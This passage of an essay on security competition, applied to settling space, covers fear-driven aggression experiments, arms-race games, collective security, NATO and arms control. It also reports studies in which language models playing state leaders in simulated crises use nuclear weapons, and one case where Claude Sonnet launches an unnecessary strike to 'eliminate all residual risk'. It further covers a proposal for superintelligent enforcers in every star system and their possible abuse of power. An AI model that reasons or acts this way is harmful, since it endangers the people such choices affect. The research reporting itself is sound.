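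An earlier experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, described by Mifune and colleagues, comes closest to testing a shield. When both players could attack, nearly half did. When only the subject could attack, and so was perfectly safe, just 1 in 26 did. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) confirmed with 176 participants that people attack in this game out of fear, not spite. These results support the view that the demand for safety is instrumental and largely disappears with the threat. They don't show how the unprotected player would behave, because that player could not act. A real neighbor might see one side building a shield and attack before it was finished.

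The side with more to lose can be the more likely to attack. Mifune and colleagues also had groups of three play as a single party, with each member's money at risk. Groups facing one person attacked about twice as often as individuals facing each other, while individuals facing a group attacked no more than usual. A successful attack by the individual would have cost the group 1,200 yen, three times what the individual could lose. This may have frightened the group, or its members may have expected the lone opponent to panic. A galactic power facing a small neighbor with a few very destructive weapons could attack for either reason.

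National identity can also affect whom people attack. In *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, Gries had 320 American, Chinese and Japanese students play against one another. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and the Americans more often than they attacked their own compatriots, although the payoffs gave them no reason to.

### Weapons, secrecy and trade

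Longer games give players time to build or lose trust. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could wipe out the other's earnings and ability to strike. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it. Mutual trust considerably reduced the number of attacks. In the most hostile conditions, up to 80 percent of players attacked.

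*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added an arms race. Players earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars a round from lotteries, and in each of 12 rounds they could buy one "rocket" for a dollar. A player with more rockets could strike for another $1.50. The victim lost all past lottery earnings and 90 percent of future ones. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both. A strike brought the attacker no money, so players who cared only about money and trusted each other to be rational would never arm or attack.

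| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 45% | $7.22 |
| Both start equal and can't see each other's rockets | 10% | $7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 70% | $2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 27% | $3.27 |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and someone struck in 13 of them, usually right away. In the pairs that stayed peaceful, each player spent an average of $10.38 on rockets, out of a possible $12. Hiding the rockets made attacks rare, because an attacker could not be sure of being ahead, but it didn't make players feel safe enough to stop buying rockets.

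A narrow lead was more dangerous than a wide one. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the gap was still that small. Most of the pairs that avoided a strike had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too large for the weaker player to close in a single round. This gives some support to Mearsheimer's view that a large advantage brings safety, at least for the player who has it, though players passed through the most dangerous part of the game on the way to such a lead.

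The trading version bears most directly on abundance. In every round, the two players could divide $7 in place of their lottery winnings if they agreed on how, and they nearly always split it evenly. The two lotteries together never paid more than $6.80, so a deal could always leave both better off. A strike ended the trading, which made war less attractive. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 percent, but spending on rockets did not fall, so the players seem to have felt they needed as many weapons as before. The gain from trade also depended on the other player's survival, which would not be true of two civilizations that each got rich alone in their own galaxies.

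Communication and payments also help prevent fighting, within limits. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied a rising power that makes offers to a declining one, which can accept or fight before its chances get worse. Wars were less common when the two sides could communicate, when they met repeatedly, when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit to later terms. In *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, one player could offer the other money to avoid a fight, but the offer wasn't binding. Some pairs avoided fighting, and pairs were 44 percent more likely to do so if the players had earned their roles instead of getting them at random. However, proposers whose offers failed then spent more on the fight, which canceled the benefit.

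### Language models in simulated crises

AI systems might not share human fears, so researchers have begun to put language models in charge of imaginary states. In an early wargame study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), most of the models escalated, some built up arms against each other, and in rare cases this led them to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that these escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

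The most detailed simulation since then is by Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose an action from a list of 30, which ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The models differed considerably:

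| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic attack | Games in which it started all-out war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself. The simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and it did this when GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in another. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks led the other side to back down only a quarter of the time.

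Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a fixed end. A side has less reason to wait when its last chance is approaching, and rivals racing to settle the galaxy could be in the same position.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose among fixed options in scenarios written by specialists, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models chose to threaten or use them in 8 to 23 percent of answers. When the researchers added sentences that put the state's survival at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, this rate rose significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

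The length of the games explains part of the difference from Payne's results. If each side had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, at least one side would use them in just under half of all games, which is still far below 95 percent. Payne's models also faced an opponent that responded to their moves, a contest they could win or lose, and in some scenarios a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Jensen and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent answers, with all five runs of a question matching for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts.

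Only one of these simulations varied how much the model's side already had. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game. The opponent had no such weapons and could not retaliate. The country held 10, 30 or 55 percent of a valuable resource, while its opponent held 55, 30 or 10 percent. With 55 percent, it was certain to win without a strike. These are the shares of English-language runs in which each model launched one anyway:

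| Model | Country has 10% | Country has 30% | Country has 55% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A stronger position made some models much less aggressive and had no effect on others. In one run, Claude Sonnet justified an unnecessary strike by writing that it "eliminates all residual risk" with no downside. This is another case of the argument from certainty, because the model had nothing to lose by launching under the rules, so even a tiny gain in safety was enough to justify a strike. The prompt left out civilians and described the model's leaders as expecting it to win.

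Small changes in wording mattered as much as resources did. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the same prompt in Japanese, it never launched from the winning position. When the English prompt included an instruction to write out the analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent.

### From small games to star systems

Subjects in an hour-long game risk losing only a few dollars. Such games can show that fear alone is enough to make people attack, and which rule changes make attacks more or less common, but not how often people would attack if their lives depended on the choice. Higher stakes would make being attacked worse, which favors striking first, but would also give people more reason to avoid starting a war by mistake.

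The risk of being attacked also grows with the number of neighbors. One unprovoked attacker in 26 is reassuring in a two-player game, but a person with 20 independent neighbors of that kind would have about a 54 percent chance of being attacked by at least one of them. The risk could rise or fall over time. Nearly half the strikes in the basic arms race came in the second round, so pairs that get through the early rounds may stay peaceful for a long time, but no laboratory experiment can test whether that holds over a million years.

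Role-play also may not show how an AI system would protect resources of its own. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches imaginary missiles may be imitating the Cold War strategists in its training data, or doing what the game's rules reward. The simulations are still evidence against the hopeful assumption that AI systems would all be restrained in the same way. If some models never launch and others always do under identical instructions, a cautious party with many AI neighbors would have to prepare for the most aggressive of them.

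## Collective security among states

A state can share the work of defending against its most dangerous neighbor with other states. Suppose ten states have 100 units of resources each, one unit of defense offsets one unit of attack, and one state uses all of its units to attack another. Alone, the victim would need all 100 of its own units to hold out. If the nine states other than the attacker shared the defense equally, each would contribute about 11 units.

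Pooling defense could make safety a satiable need for each member of a coalition. The owner of one star can never match the owner of a galaxy. But in a large coalition that spends 11 percent of its resources on defense, the star's owner contributes 11 percent of the star's resources and is safe as long as the coalition is strong enough. The coalition's need for security is still relative, because it has to grow when its potential attackers do.

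### Collective security and its neighbors

Collective security is an arrangement in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Three other arrangements also spare states from matching every rival alone:

| Arrangement | Whom the parties act against | Why they act | Who controls the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective security | Any aggressor, including a member | They promised everyone in advance | Each member |
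| Alliance | An enemy outside the group | They promised their allies in advance | Each member |
| Balance of power | Whoever is becoming too strong | It suits them at the time | Each state |
| World state | Anyone who breaks its laws | Enforcing the law is its job | The world government |

Under collective security, states promise to act together against any aggressor, which is then supposed to face nearly all of them at once. A balance of power also produces coalitions, but they tend to form late and include only the states that feel threatened. A world state would make collective security unnecessary, but people would then need protection from the world state. The League of Nations and the United Nations were attempts at collective security, whereas NATO began as a defense against one particular state, the Soviet Union.

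### How large the coalition has to be

The arithmetic for a lone defender also applies to a coalition. Members who together hold a share c of all resources are safe from everyone else when c is at least k/(1 + k), which is half if k is 1. This assumes that the members can send all their forces to wherever the attack comes.

Now suppose they have to guard n separate places and can't move forces between them in time. The attackers can concentrate on any one place, so each place needs a garrison that could stop all of them, and c has to be at least nk(1 − c). For example, if four of ten equal states form a coalition and k is 0.5:

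1. The six outsiders hold 60 percent of all resources and might spend it all on attack.
2. Stopping them in one place takes half as much, or 30 percent.
3. The coalition holds 40 percent, so it is safe if its forces can move.
4. If each of the four members needs its own garrison, the coalition needs 120 percent of all resources, three times what it has.

The table shows how many of the ten states have to join before the members are safe from the rest:

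| Defense cost ratio (k) | Forces can move to the fight | Each member needs its own garrison |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 |

When members of a coalition can't move forces to help one another, each has to hold out with its own resources. The coalition still helps, but only because its members are no longer potential attackers.

Distance weakens pooling because attackers can spend years assembling a force before they strike, while the defenders' allies start to move only when they learn of the attack. If the nearest ally is 5 light-years away and its ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, help arrives 55 years after the attack begins. Strong local defenses would make the wait easier to survive, and a coalition with a very low k has less need to pool anything. Distant allies could also promise to punish the attacker instead of rescuing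 the victim, since punishment works as a threat even if it arrives late.

A coalition's members also have to be safe from each other. If the largest member turns on the others, they can hold out only if it owns no more than 1/(1 + k) of all resources, which is half if k is 1. Defending against several aggressors at once takes much more than defending against one. If two of the ten equal states attacked and k were 1, each of the others would need 25 units for defense. With four aggressors, each would need 67, and six aggressors would defeat the remaining four states.

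### The dispute over trust

The arithmetic depends on members keeping their promises. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, argues that they have little reason to expect this of one another. He describes three norms on which collective security depends. States must give up using force to change the status quo, treat an attack on any member as an attack on themselves, and trust one another to do both. He considers trust the most important, because a state that has forgone its own alliances is exposed if the others back out.

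Mearsheimer's main objection is that the theory doesn't explain where this trust would come from. Collective security is meant to deal with states that turn aggressive, so it assumes that no state can be sure of the others' intentions. He considers it unfair to say, as some critics do, that collective security is feasible only when it is unnecessary because it needs members who already accept the status quo. In his view, the system needs only most states to be peaceful, though he doubts that it could handle more than two aggressive great powers at once.

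Mearsheimer then lists nine practical requirements for collective security, several of which concern judgment. Members have to agree on who the aggressor is, though people still argue about who started the First World War. They have to oppose every act of aggression, even ones like Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which drove out the murderous Pol Pot. They also have to work with old enemies and, if necessary, fight their friends, though Mearsheimer finds it hard to imagine the United States using force against Britain or Israel.

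Collective security also requires members to be willing to bear the burdens of war. Each member would prefer to leave the fighting to others, as Britain, France and Russia each preferred in the First World War. A large coalition is slow to assemble, and because its members promise to defend one another, every local war becomes an international one. Democracies want to debate each war before they join it. States that renounce war because they hate it may also be unwilling to fight for a stranger.

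The political scientists Charles and Clifford Kupchan defended collective security in 1991 and again in a 1995 reply to Mearsheimer. They argued that an aggressor is more likely to face overwhelming force if states organize beforehand than if each waits to see whether its own interests are at risk. Regular cooperation would also give members better information about one another's intentions. If collective security failed, the most threatened states would still band together, as they would have without it.

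That last reply is only partly convincing. It holds for members that have kept their own arms and allies in case the promise fails, but such members have saved little by joining. Members that cut back save much more but are in much greater danger if nobody comes to defend them. Collective security can therefore reduce the demand for resources only as far as states rely on it and accept this danger.

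The Kupchans recommended that post-Cold War Europe adopt a concert, in which the great powers agree on rules for managing disputes among themselves and with smaller states. They saw this as a looser form of collective security, while Mearsheimer sees it as balance-of-power politics conducted more politely. The Concert of Europe worked fairly well from 1815 to 1823, when no great power had much to gain by fighting another, then declined until the Crimean War ended it. Betts (1992), in *Systems for Peace or Causes of War?*, also stresses that the Concert's members still cared about the balance of power. Betts worried that collective security might fail when states needed it, and also that states might honor it when they shouldn't, pulling great powers into a small war.

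Even sympathetic scholars have doubted that the strict version could exist. Mearsheimer quotes Inis Claude, a major theorist of collective security, as accepting that it is "unrealistic". Walt (2025) writes in *‘Collective Security’ Is on Life Support* that collective security in this sense cannot have died, because "it was never alive". Ruggie, another scholar who answered Mearsheimer, points out that American leaders after 1945 wanted more than a favorable balance of power, and built the UN and NATO over realists' objections. This shows that states will create such institutions, but not that the institutions will protect them.

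### From Manchuria to Kuwait

The League of Nations began work in 1920 and had some early successes. It settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Aaland Islands, and its pressure helped remove foreign troops from Albania. Mearsheimer counts six serious tests in the 1930s and judges that the League failed all of them.

In 1931 Japan seized Manchuria, in northeastern China. The League of Nations sent a commission, which took about a year to report. By then Japan had set up a puppet state, and in 1933 it left the League. Kissinger (1994), in *Diplomacy*, notes that the League had no machinery for imposing sanctions. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, members did impose sanctions but left out oil, which the Italian army needed most. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Italy took the Ethiopian capital seven months after invading.

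Britain and France, both League members, were together far stronger than Italy, but they wanted Italian help against Germany and feared starting a war. In the formula for a coalition's safety, c should therefore count only the resources that members would commit. A coalition that has 90 percent of the world's resources but commits only a hundredth of them is weaker than one that has 20 percent and commits all of them.

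The UN's founders gave five great powers a veto in the Security Council, so the UN can act only against states that none of the five protects. When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, the Council could recommend military help for the South because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Sixteen countries sent combat forces, and most of the troops they sent were American. They drove the North Koreans back and then advanced far into the North, which brought China into the war. The armistice of 1953 left the border close to where it had been.

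South Korea survived with the UN's help, whereas the League of Nations failed to save Ethiopia. Mearsheimer nevertheless writes that the UN never faced a serious test of collective security during the Cold War. Even if the Korean War counts as a test, it is weak evidence for the theory. The United States had its own reasons to fight, and other states were not united against the aggressor, since two of the strongest Communist states were helping it.

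Kuwait comes much closer to an example of collective security. Iraq conquered it in two days in August 1990, and no great power took Iraq's side. The Security Council authorized force, and a broad coalition led by the United States freed Kuwait almost seven months after the invasion. Mearsheimer calls the effort impressive but thinks states will put little faith in help that comes months after an enemy has conquered them. By pooling their forces, states punished Iraq and liberated Kuwait but did not prevent the conquest, and they depended on one country that could move half a million troops across the world.

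### NATO and the states outside it

NATO makes a narrower promise than the League did. Under Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. But each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean sending an army or supplies. The members have invoked the article only once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. No outside power has invaded a member's territory in Europe or North America, though nobody can tell how many would have tried without the promise.

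Ukraine had a weaker promise. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders but not to fight for it. In 2008 NATO announced that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, but gave no date. Russia invaded Georgia that year and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the 2022 invasion. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* concludes that the war exposed the shortcomings of Europe's existing security architecture.

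Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were also Soviet republics, and their armies are far smaller than Ukraine's. They joined NATO in 2004, and Russia has not invaded them. This suggests that a security guarantee makes a large difference, but Russian leaders have also attached more importance to Ukraine, which may explain some of the contrast. Mearsheimer has argued that the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO helped cause the war. If he is right, a guarantee may endanger a state just before it joins, even if it protects the state afterwards.

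Estonia will spend about 5 percent of its output on defense in 2026, a larger share than almost any other NATO member, compared with Ukraine's 40 percent in 2025. Because Ukraine is paying for a war and Estonia for deterrence, the difference measures only the savings from a security guarantee that succeeds in preventing war.

Alliances may also make a general war more likely by sorting states into two camps. Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay (2022), in *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network*, modeled the ties between states as numbers ranging from hostile to friendly. Each tie tends to return to its normal peacetime level, but third parties also put pressure on it, since an enemy's enemy makes a natural friend. If this pressure becomes strong enough, the network jumps from mild relations to strong friendships and hatreds, which represent general war. With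 two opposed blocs, the jump happens at a lower level of pressure. Peace returns only when the pressure has fallen well below the level at which war began. This result comes from a model, not a count of real wars, but it is a reason to prefer one coalition open to every state over two that guard against each other.

### Who pays for the common defense

Members of a successful alliance may be tempted to let others pay for it. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treat deterrence as a public good, because a force that deters an attack on one ally protects all of them. They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose the two provide Q units of defense in total, each unit costs 1, and another unit is worth 20/Q to Big Atlantis and 10/Q to Little Atlantis.

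1. Alone, Big Atlantis buys 20 units and Little Atlantis buys 10, because at those amounts another unit is worth exactly what it costs.
2. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still wants a total of 20.
3. Little Atlantis now gets 20 units free. Another would be worth only 0.5 to it, so it buys none.
4. Another unit is worth 30/Q to the two together, so they would do best with 30 units but end up with 20.

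The larger ally pays too much of the cost, and the alliance as a whole buys too little defense. In practice the imbalance is smaller, because free protection leaves the smaller ally richer and it spends part of the gain on defense. Olson and Zeckhauser also expect the imbalance to disappear when the danger is extreme. Britain, for example, did not relax its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces joined the fight.

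In 1964, NATO members with larger economies generally spent a larger share of their national product on defense, as Olson and Zeckhauser predicted. The United States spent 9 percent and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. The four largest economies all spent at least 5.5 percent, while among the other ten members only Portugal and Turkey spent more than 5 percent. Portugal was fighting colonial wars in Africa, which did little for its allies. Zeckhauser later wrote that the United States had been getting about as much help as it should have expected.

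The pattern is weaker today. The United States still pays more than its share, with 52 percent of the allies' combined output and 60 percent of their defense spending in 2025, according to Airforce Technology (2026). That overstates its contribution to NATO, because many American forces are there for Asia and the Middle East. But the members that spend the largest share of their output are no longer the largest ones. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian research center, gives these estimates for 2026:

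| Member | Defense spending as a share of output |
|---|---:|
| Lithuania | 5.33% |
| Estonia | 5.11% |
| Latvia | 4.92% |
| Poland | 4.68% |
| United States | Between 3.0% and 3.5% |
| European members and Canada together | 2.53% |
| Slovenia | 1.61% |

The top four all border Russia or its ally Belarus. They seem to see their forces as more than a contribution to shared defense, with good reason, because a Polish tank protects Poland before it protects Portugal. E-International Relations lists this national benefit among the objections to the free-riding account, along with the influence and arms sales that large spenders gain.

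European members and Canada have also raised their defense spending quickly, from 1.4 percent of their output in 2014 to 2.3 percent in 2025, by NATO's figures. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that this spending grew by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, then by 54 percent in the next three years. These members will provide about 43 percent of NATO's total in 2026, up from 30 percent in 2021.

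Fear of Russia explains much of this rise in spending, but doubt about the United States probably explains some of it. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) describes the Europeans as filling gaps left by a declining American role. If allies are arming because they trust the American guarantee less, their higher spending looks like fairer burden-sharing but is also a sign that pooling defence is working less well.

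Free-riding leaves an alliance with too few arms, rather than creating an unlimited demand for them, and it gets worse as more members join. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that in a very large group usually nobody has a reason to contribute voluntarily, which is why governments collect taxes. A coalition of a few dozen states can survive on self-interest and embarrassment, but a coalition of billions of star owners would probably have to force its members to contribute, which would make it more like a government.

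### Limits and inspection

Pooling increases the force defenders can bring to a fight, and arms control reduces the force attackers can bring. Suppose the ten equal states agree to limit themselves to 5 units of arms each. If k is 1, a state that wants to stand alone against the other nine now needs 45 units instead of 900. If nine members pool their forces against one attacker, each must supply just over half a unit.

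New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, shows how this works in practice. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it took effect in 2011 and set three limits for each side:

- 1,550 deployed warheads, compared with 6,000 under the START treaty of 1991.
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers.
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not in use, so that neither side could keep a large reserve ready for quick expansion.

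Under the limits, a bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more, and warheads in storage did not count.

Each side told the other how many warheads were on each missile, and could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. In ten of these, inspectors could visit an operating base, pick a missile and count its warheads under their covers. By a rough calculation, if a country had put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, inspectors choosing at random would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of these in a year, and a 99.5 percent chance in five years. If it had cheated on only 1 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent in a year and 39 percent in five. Inspections are therefore likely to catch violations large enough to change the balance, but often miss small ones, which matter much less.

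Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. It later offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty's end, but the United States did not take up the offer. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, warns that losing the exchange of information encourages each side to plan for the worst case. If a government can no longer confirm that its rival has 1,550 deployed warheads, it may plan for 3,000, and its rival will see the resulting buildup.

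Nothing has replaced the treaty. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps toward limits. The next day, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the Arms Control Association's Daryl Kimball proposes that the three countries, Britain and France begin by freezing the size of their forces.

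President Trump said on the morning of the summit that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. He also said that deep cuts would be hard for him, and that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000. Ten would be enough if a country's need didn't depend on what its rivals had, but the governments are bargaining over the relative size of their arsenals.

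Arms control can also conflict with collective security. A coalition that intends to punish aggressors needs forces that can attack, and its members may fear one another's forces. Deep cuts in arms make everyone less dangerous but could leave the coalition too weak to act.

Inspection helps only if it reveals a violation before the violation becomes decisive. Mearsheimer notes that even scholars who are optimistic about international institutions expect less of them in military matters, because one betrayal can destroy the victim. New START's inspectors had time to detect violations because submarines and missile bases take years to build. If automated factories could double a country's forces every month, a violator that went unnoticed for six months would have 64 times the force it started with. Between stars, inspectors' reports would take years to arrive. Even if forces doubled only once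 a year, a violator 5 light-years away could have 32 times the reported force by the time the report arrived, so inspectors would need the power to stop a violation on the spot.

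## Proposals to enforce peace across star systems

Stopping violations as they happen would require a powerful inspector in every settled star system. Forethought proposes something very close to this in its nightwatchman essay because it expects any scheme that punishes aggressors afterwards to fail over cosmic distances.

### Why punishment comes too late

If an aggressor conquers a galaxy and the nearest power able to respond is 2.5 million light-years away, news of the conquest takes 2.5 million years to reach that power. Projectiles sent in response at 90 percent of the speed of light take another 2.78 million years, so the punishment arrives about 5.3 million years after the conquest. If the aggressor gave each year a millionth less weight than the year before, this punishment would count for about half a percent as much as an immediate one.

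Strong defenses make punishment even harder because they protect not only peaceful owners but also a conqueror that has had millions of years to fortify what it seized. Forethought adds that no one in particular would be responsible for punishing the aggressor. The owners of each nearby galaxy would prefer to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defenses, so a single conquest could lead every neighbor to arm without anyone helping the victim.

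Governments would struggle over much shorter distances too. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. A message traveling at the speed of light would take more than four years to reach the nearest star to the Sun. An empire run like the British one could not hold even two neighboring star systems, although nobody knows how quickly cohesion declines as the delay grows.

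### A nightwatchman on every probe

The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Forethought's August 2026 essay would give this role to a superintelligence in every settled system:

1. Before anyone leaves the solar system, people agree on a short universal code. It protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. They might delay all launches until they have thought the code through and know which technologies are dangerous.
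2. Every probe that leaves carries a nightwatchman. Very slow probes, and those that can't reproduce themselves, could safely go without one.
3. In the new colony, the nightwatchman stays powerful enough to defeat anyone there. It monitors heavy industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
4. It lets no probe leave the colony without a copy of itself, and it enforces rules against wasting resources in a race for speed.
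5. It stops anything the code prohibits, which probably means that it or a trusted delegate must audit how the colony uses its computers.
6. People in different systems can ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts between them. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes for public goods such as research.
7. A legitimate authority can send updates, for instance after a vote for a new prohibition or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe.
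8. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people have settled every reachable star, ideally once the expansion of space has carried the galaxies out of contact with one another.

Forethought took the idea from one sentence in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A. The nightwatchman there has the narrower job of stopping colonies from sending probes to seize what belongs to others. The idea is older than both texts, and Forethought credits a forum comment by Avi Parrack and earlier discussions at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research center. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which proposes a similar guardian for Earth, mentions that Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering nearly the same idea in 2022.

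The nightwatchman has to leave no later than the first dangerous probe. If a rogue probe set off for a star 20 light-years away at 90 percent of the speed of light, and a nightwatchman followed ten years later at 99 percent, the rogue would have about eight years at the star before the nightwatchman arrived. If its industry doubled every year, the rogue would by then be about 256 times as strong as when it landed.

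Holding every probe back until the nightwatchman is ready would waste very little. By Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable stars out of reach, so a thousand years of debate would lose about one part in five million. Making everyone wait would be much harder than accepting that loss, since anyone who left early might claim far more than a fair share.

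### How enforcement would change the need for arms

If the nightwatchmen were reliable, the owner of one star could live unarmed beside the owner of a galaxy. In the lone-defender calculation, the defender needs so many resources because everyone else might spend everything they have on attack. Under this proposal, the nightwatchmen in the larger owner's systems would stop an invasion fleet while it was being built.

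The nightwatchman's own forces would still require resources. Suppose the inhabitants of a system could turn a fraction f of its resources into weapons before the nightwatchman noticed. It would then need about k × f of the system's resources to defeat them, where k is the amount of resources needed to defeat each unit the inhabitants put into weapons. If k is 1, the nightwatchman needs 1 percent of the system's resources if it notices a buildup at 1 percent, and 30 percent if it notices only at 30 percent. It therefore needs more weapons when privacy protections limit its surveillance.

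This cost doesn't depend on how rich other systems are. Total spending on enforcement would grow as people settled more stars, but the share of each system's resources spent on it would stay the same and could be very small. Enforcement would turn security from a relative need into a satiable one, as long as the nightwatchmen covered everyone. If one galaxy escaped them, or if aliens arrived, the rest would again need defenses that grew with a rival's strength. Defense against aliens is one of the public goods that Forethought thinks taxes might pay for.

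Most of the remaining demand for security could come before the launch. A party that secretly controlled the code would control every colony, so rivals would have strong reasons to spy on the code's designers, bribe them or threaten war over its wording. The proposal moves competition for security to the solar system, where distance protects defenders much less.

### A permanent code

Forethought's first objection to its own proposal is that people might lock in a bad code. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while rogue actors will get around the wording of one that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government could make its laws permanent.

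Even a short code can contain terms that are hard to define. The *AI 2040* supplement includes rules against torture and slavery, but acknowledges that an advanced superintelligence might have to reflect for some time to work out exactly what those words cover. An early mistake in the definitions could leave billions of minds without protection, or give the nightwatchmen a reason to interfere in lives that are strange but harmless.

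Correcting such a mistake would be slow. To hold a vote across a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, an authority at the center would need 50,000 years to send out the question, 50,000 to collect the most distant ballots and 50,000 to announce the result. The most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving updates. Forethought doesn't expect many updates to be necessary, because scientists will probably have found the physical dangers before anyone leaves. That is reasonable for physics, but moral rules may need more updates, since people's views about slavery and torture have changed greatly in the last 300 years.

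An end date would limit the damage from a bad code, and Forethought points out that most lives might come after it, in galaxies that can no longer affect each other. But ending enforcement would end the protection against astronomical suffering. It could also revive the fear of neighbors, because stars within one galaxy would remain within reach of each other after the galaxies had drifted apart. Their owners would know the date in advance and might prepare for it. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to use nuclear weapons when the game had a fixed end.

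A softer version would require people to renew the nightwatchmen's authority at intervals. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* recommends making new institutions explicitly temporary through reauthorization clauses, citing the satellite organization Intelsat as an example. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973, which they could do because Intelsat had no means of resisting them. A nightwatchman would be stronger than everyone else in its system, so people could end its authority only if it gave up power voluntarily.

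### One flaw in every system

Forethought wants perfect reliability, meaning an expected number of failures far below one across all civilizations and the whole future. With 10²¹ star systems, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10²¹. Nobody could confirm such a low probability by testing. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about the software would be enough, but a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right.

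If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could put every colony at risk. Using several designs reduces this danger but makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. The better choice depends on what a failure could do. Suppose each design has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw:

| | One design everywhere | 100 designs, each guarding 1% of systems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that at least one design is flawed | 1% | 63% |
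| Systems affected if so | All | Usually 1% or 2% |

Using different nightwatchman designs in different systems is much safer if a failure would at worst cause a local war, because the 98 percent of systems whose nightwatchmen still work could probably contain the rest. It is much more dangerous if a single unguarded system could set off vacuum decay. Putting three different designs in every system, each able to stop a prohibited act, would help with both problems, because the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But every system would then have three superintelligences that might abuse their power instead of one.

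### Surveillance and the guarantee

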